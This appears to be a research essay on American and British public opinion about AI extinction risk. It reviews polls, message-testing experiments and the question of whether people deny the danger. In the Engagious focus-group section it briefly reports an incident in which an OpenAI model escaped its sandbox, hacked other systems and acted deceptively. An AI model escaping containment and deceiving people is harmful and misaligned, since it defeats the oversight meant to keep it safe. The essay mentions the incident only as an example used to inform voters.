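Most people who are concerned about human survival want slower AI development and safety standards. But about half of those who are not concerned, possibly more, also want safety standards. At least 24% of people who see a moderate or greater risk do not support a pause.

Differences between groups in the 2023 survey also suggest that people want a pause for reasons other than fear of extinction. The oldest adults supported a pause the most, although older people were less likely to think AI might cause extinction. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose the pause, even though women were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

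Many people who want AI slowed are probably thinking about their jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will replace him. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Support for slowing AI is therefore weak evidence of a special aversion to ruin.

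### Why do so few people call AI a priority?

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off their list, which leaves about 2% who expected it and named AI. That means roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, the difference could be somewhat larger, or there may be none.

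Jain's headline that these voters don't care goes too far, because they could name at most two issues. Someone who ranked AI third would look the same as someone who had never thought about it.

Denial is a poor explanation for this group, since people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely haven't convinced themselves the danger is small. Denial could be more common among people who call extinction unlikely, but we can't tell from the polls whether they are in denial or honestly doubt the danger. Few people reject the danger outright (7% in the Politico poll).

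Some people may hide a belief that AI could cause human extinction for fear of sounding unhinged. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap may mean that some people hid their own belief, or just that people guessed too high.

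In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Fatalists should see little point in such rules, so most Americans don't seem to be fatalistic about AI itself. But many are pessimistic about politics. CBS News found that two thirds think government policy probably or certainly won't ensure that people use AI appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A voter who wants AI regulated but expects neither party to do it properly has little reason to choose a candidate on that issue.

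Religion may also encourage fatalism, since Americans who expected a supernatural end of the world supported less extreme action against global risks.

If AI safety is a low priority, people will probably support it when it seems to require little sacrifice and hesitate when it seems to require a lot. The answers about falling behind other countries fit this. But low priority alone doesn't easily explain the answers of voters who think extinction is likely. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' study required a 30% chance of extinction this century before giving it top priority, and these voters presumably put the chance higher.

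People who think AI could end humanity may not expect it to happen soon. In the 2023 survey, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9% thought so within ten. A voter who expects the danger decades from now could sensibly put this year's rent first, although waiting would be a mistake if prevention takes decades.

They may also have answered without much conviction, since their answers change a lot with the wording. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, with no time limit given. Rethink Priorities found half that share when it asked about the next 50 years. Karger's test with the odds of rare events showed that the public's percentage estimates were even less stable.

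Some of the answers could be careless. Roser leaves out polls that let anyone sign up, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. Errors of that size could badly distort any estimate of what a small group, such as people who believe AI could end humanity, thinks.

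People seem only weakly convinced that AI could end humanity, and more worried about other things. That explanation fits the polls better than denial or fatalism does. Their views on the speed of AI look firmer. In three differently worded polls, between 64% and 77% wanted slower development or thought it was too fast.

Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. His evidence is that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. People can learn about unemployment from experience but not about extinction, though a smaller disaster might change their minds in time.

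### Has concern risen as AI has advanced?

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that Americans' concern about the growing use of AI in daily life rose sharply in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. That concern has hardly changed since, although AI has become far more capable.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
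|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

This question could miss a real increase in fear, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer today even if they had become much more worried. It also doesn't mention extinction.

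Fear of extinction seems to have grown. In 2023, 44% of respondents told YouGov that extinction from AI was likely. In October 2025, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, though the difference in wording may explain part of the rise. YouGov (2025) also found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year.

Other measures have moved less steadily. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in a Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, but attitudes had improved for two years before that. In March 2026, 55% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said so, even though warnings about rogue AI agents had recently been in the news.

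Opinion has also divided along party lines. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has resisted slowing AI for fear of helping China. Some Republicans may be following his lead, so their answers may reflect party loyalty as well as their view of the danger.

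Americans are also more pessimistic than people in most of 32 countries about AI's effects on jobs and online disinformation, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. The study compared countries, so it doesn't show that using AI makes a person more afraid of it.

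## What happens when people are told that AI could end humanity?

In experiments, people who read or hear that AI could end humanity usually come to think the danger is somewhat greater and to support regulation more. But when researchers compare extinction with other harms from AI as a reason to act, extinction comes last. None of the studies so far shows that warnings cause denial, although several could not have detected it.

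### Do warnings change what people believe?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about threats to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about the benefits of AI. A comparison group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

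Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The first two ratings measure belief more than worry, so they are useful for detecting denial. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

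| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
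| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 was 7% of the range of the five-point scale. In every group, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The only evidence of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms in the second experiment. It was probably chance, because it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. Even if individuals can worry about both kinds of harm, institutions may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle whether talk of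 extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

Beliefs moved further at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026, which Kestin and Soares (2026) describe in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

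Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

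The talk had the most effect on people who knew least about the subject.

| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

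The attendees had chosen to go to an evening talk about the end of humanity, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. No comparison group heard a different lecture, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Of the 129 people who answered beforehand, 40 do not appear in the matched results. If those who disliked the message were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the talk would look more persuasive than it was.

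### Fear, hope and support for regulation

In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, researchers compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk from AI. All three messages raised people's sense of the risk, and the fearful one raised it the most. All three also increased support for regulating AI, but the hopeful one increased it the most, partly because it convinced people that regulation would work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

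This fits research on health warnings, in which frightening messages have more effect when people also hear that the recommended action works. People who read the fearful or hopeful message also became more inclined to look for information about AI risks and to discuss them, which is the opposite of what we would expect from people in denial.

People may also support regulation without believing that AI could end humanity. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups the research firm held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script in favour of safety rules and used dials to show their reactions. In the first round, they supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory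 reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

The first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed real to them.

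This was not a controlled experiment. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a handful of focus groups can't show how common a reaction is. But the result suggests that people who dismissed the first script were mostly unconvinced, not in denial, because the second script made the truth more frightening and they believed it more. Denial may still be part of the explanation, since people find it harder to fool themselves when the evidence is clear.

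### Which warnings move people to act?

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 to see which arguments turn concern about AI into action. It tested 11 arguments, each about a different harm, on 3,467 British participants. According to the lab's own short account in Waging Nonviolence, *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the argument about environmental damage moved people the most and the one about extinction the least. Losing jobs to AI, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower than environmental damage.

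On the lab's index of willingness to act, the argument about the environment scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The strongest argument scored exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scored the others relative to it. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that they were 14% willing.

The absolute meaning of a score of 14 depends on what zero represents. As an invented example, suppose the index measured only petition signing, and 30% of people signed after reading about the environment. If zero meant that nobody signed, a score of 14 would mean that about 4% signed after reading about extinction. If zero meant the 25% who would have signed without reading anything, it would mean that nearly 26% did. The extinction argument would be a failure in the first case, but only slightly weaker than the best argument in the second.

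The index probably covers more than petitions. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website that connects donors with projects, the lab said it planned to measure both people's intentions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That absolute figure is useful, but it combines the results for all 11 arguments.

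Small differences between the arguments may also be due to chance. If the lab divided people evenly, about 315 read each argument. With a quarter of people signing, two groups could easily differ by up to seven percentage points even if the arguments were equally good. So the gap between first and last place is more trustworthy than the order of the arguments in between.

In the trial, willingness to act was associated more with anger than with fear or anxiety. This may be because fear is a poor motive for action, or because people who were already politically active reacted more angrily. The wording of the extinction argument also seems to have been part of the problem. Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did, perhaps because they could more easily picture how it would happen.

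Environmental arguments also give people a local decision to influence, an advantage that has little to do with how bad the harm is. A data centre needs planning permission, a water permit and the approval of elected officials, so its opponents know whom to write to and can win. Waging Nonviolence reports that Seattle residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, and Seattle became the largest American city to adopt a moratorium on data centres. Someone who fears extinction has no such local decision to influence, and a single town's refusal would barely slow AI development. People may be less willing to act on extinction because they see less they can do about it, even if they think it would be worse.

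### The case for leading with everyday harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction when they talk about AI. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. They argue that campaigners who want strict rules need to make voters care more about AI, because most people favour regulating it but rank it below other issues, and lobbyists and officials tend to decide policy when the public pays little attention.

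They give three reasons why talking about extinction is a bad way to do this. People avoid reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid takeover by AI sounds unrealistic to them. And they engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an event that has never happened.

Of the three reasons, only the reluctance to think about death would count as denial. That explanation is also the weakest, because it relies on terror management theory, whose findings have replicated poorly.

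Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

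This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and the researchers did not check whether anyone acted afterwards. People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them.

Other evidence comes from internet searches. Americans rarely searched for "AI extinction" even after prominent warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the news covered suicides linked to chatbots. Many other things changed over the same years, so the searches are only weak evidence of what caused people's interest.

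Other experiments support the view that concrete harms are persuasive. In a study reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. In an online experiment by the economist Brodeur and others, negative messages about the energy AI uses increased support for regulation. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

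### The case for still talking about extinction

Warnings about extinction raise belief in the danger, and the experiment with fearful and hopeful messages shows they can also raise support for regulation. A message can have both effects and still come last in a contest with other messages. A campaigner with time for only one message may do better with another subject, but has no reason to think that mentioning extinction will do harm.

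People who join a campaign over an everyday harm may also want policies that do nothing to prevent extinction. Moving a data centre to another town saves the first town's water but leaves the AI just as dangerous. Banning companion chatbots for children would not slow the development of more powerful models. Campaigners may hope that these supporters will later start to worry about extinction, but none of these studies followed people long enough to see whether this happens.

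Supporters of messages about everyday harms reply that the same institutions can deal with these harms and with threats to humanity's survival. A regulator that tests chatbots for their effects on children could later test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and companies could report both kinds of incident through one system. This argument is plausible for testing and reporting, but much less so for an international limit on the most advanced AI, which few people would demand to protect local jobs or water.

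Some people worry about AI but reject the extinction argument, and they may refuse to join a movement that is only about extinction. People who fear extinction could likewise stay away from a movement that talked only about jobs and electricity bills. The script that Engagious found most persuasive covered both kinds of concern. It began with present harms such as lost jobs and damage to children, went on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then described a possible catastrophe and what the government could do about it.

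Politicians may respond differently from the public. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff in Britain, used warnings about extinction to help persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Politicians can act on such warnings by introducing a bill or questioning a minister, and they may also be more used to thinking about national dangers that have not happened yet.

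The support of a hundred parliamentarians does not show that extinction was the best argument, since the group might have won over more by talking about jobs. Public support can also matter later, when companies lobby against a bill. Researchers could compare the two arguments fairly by sending randomly chosen politicians similar letters about either extinction or everyday harms, asking them all to support the same measure, and counting how many did in each group.

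### Does any of this show denial?

If a warning caused denial, some people would believe in the danger less after hearing it. But a warning can also do little to move people to act without lowering their belief. Several of the studies measured only how people felt or what might make them act, so their results can't be used to distinguish between these two effects.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What happened to belief in the danger |
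|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Mainly belief | Rose on average |
| Fearful and hopeful messages | Sense of risk, policy support, interest in learning more | Rose on average |
| Kestin and Soares | Belief and priority | 29 people went up and 6 went down |
| Engagious | Reactions and policy support | Seemed to rise after a real example |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* | Concern | Not a measure of belief |
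| Social Change Lab | Concern and willingness to act, including a real petition | Not the main outcome |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages people thought would move them | Not measured |

The six people at Harvard who lowered their estimates come closest to denial, but they may simply have been persuaded by Kestin's counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Two of the six called themselves experts and may have found that argument more convincing than newcomers did. Others may have been unsure and picked a different range the second time.

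In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an older study, American and Dutch participants estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after a warning. The study could have provided more evidence about denial, but it grouped lower estimates with unchanged ones as cases in which the warning had no effect. Separating the two would show how many people lowered their estimates, as denial predicts.

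Averages can hide a minority who react badly. If 85% of people raised their estimate of the risk by four points and the other 15% lowered theirs by ten, the average would still rise by almost two points. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that warnings usually cause denial, but some people may still react that way. The results better support the claim that warnings do little to mobilise people, although most of that evidence comes from comparing messages about extinction with other messages.

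### An experiment that could decide

Even if people's belief in the danger clearly fell, that would not prove denial, because they might distrust the message. A better test would give everyone the same evidence but tell only some people that the danger has a remedy, which would make the truth less unpleasant for them.

Suppose participants in an experiment first estimate several risks from AI. One group then reads about an unrelated subject, while the rest read a warning from experts. The experts and the probability of harm they give are the same for all these readers, but half are warned of human extinction and half of something mild, such as worse search results. Some people in each half also read a convincing account of a measure that would prevent the harm. Finally, everyone estimates how likely the harm would be if nobody took any further measures.

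The question assumes that nobody uses the remedy, so reading about it should not change an honest reader's answer. For a reader in denial, though, a danger with a remedy is less frightening and so easier to believe in. If readers are in denial, those who read about the remedy should therefore give higher estimates of extinction. If the remedy only made the writer seem more trustworthy, they would give higher estimates of the mild harm as well.

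To measure whether people act, the researchers could give each person £5 and let them donate any of it to a group working to prevent the harm. For some people, they could add £2 to every £1 donated. The results would then differ depending on which of the main reasons for doing nothing about extinction applied.

| Reason for doing nothing | Effect of the remedy on belief | Effect of the remedy on donations | Effect of tripling donations when there is no remedy |
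|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rises | Rise | Little |
| Fatalism | None | Rise | Little |
| Low priority | None | Little | Rise |

The experiment would have to be large enough to detect a reaction that only a minority of people have. If 15% of people lowered their estimate by chance after reading about an unrelated subject, and 20% did so after the extinction warning, the researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would take about 4,500 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi studied. The researchers should also ask everyone again a month later, in case people accept the warning at first but reject it later.
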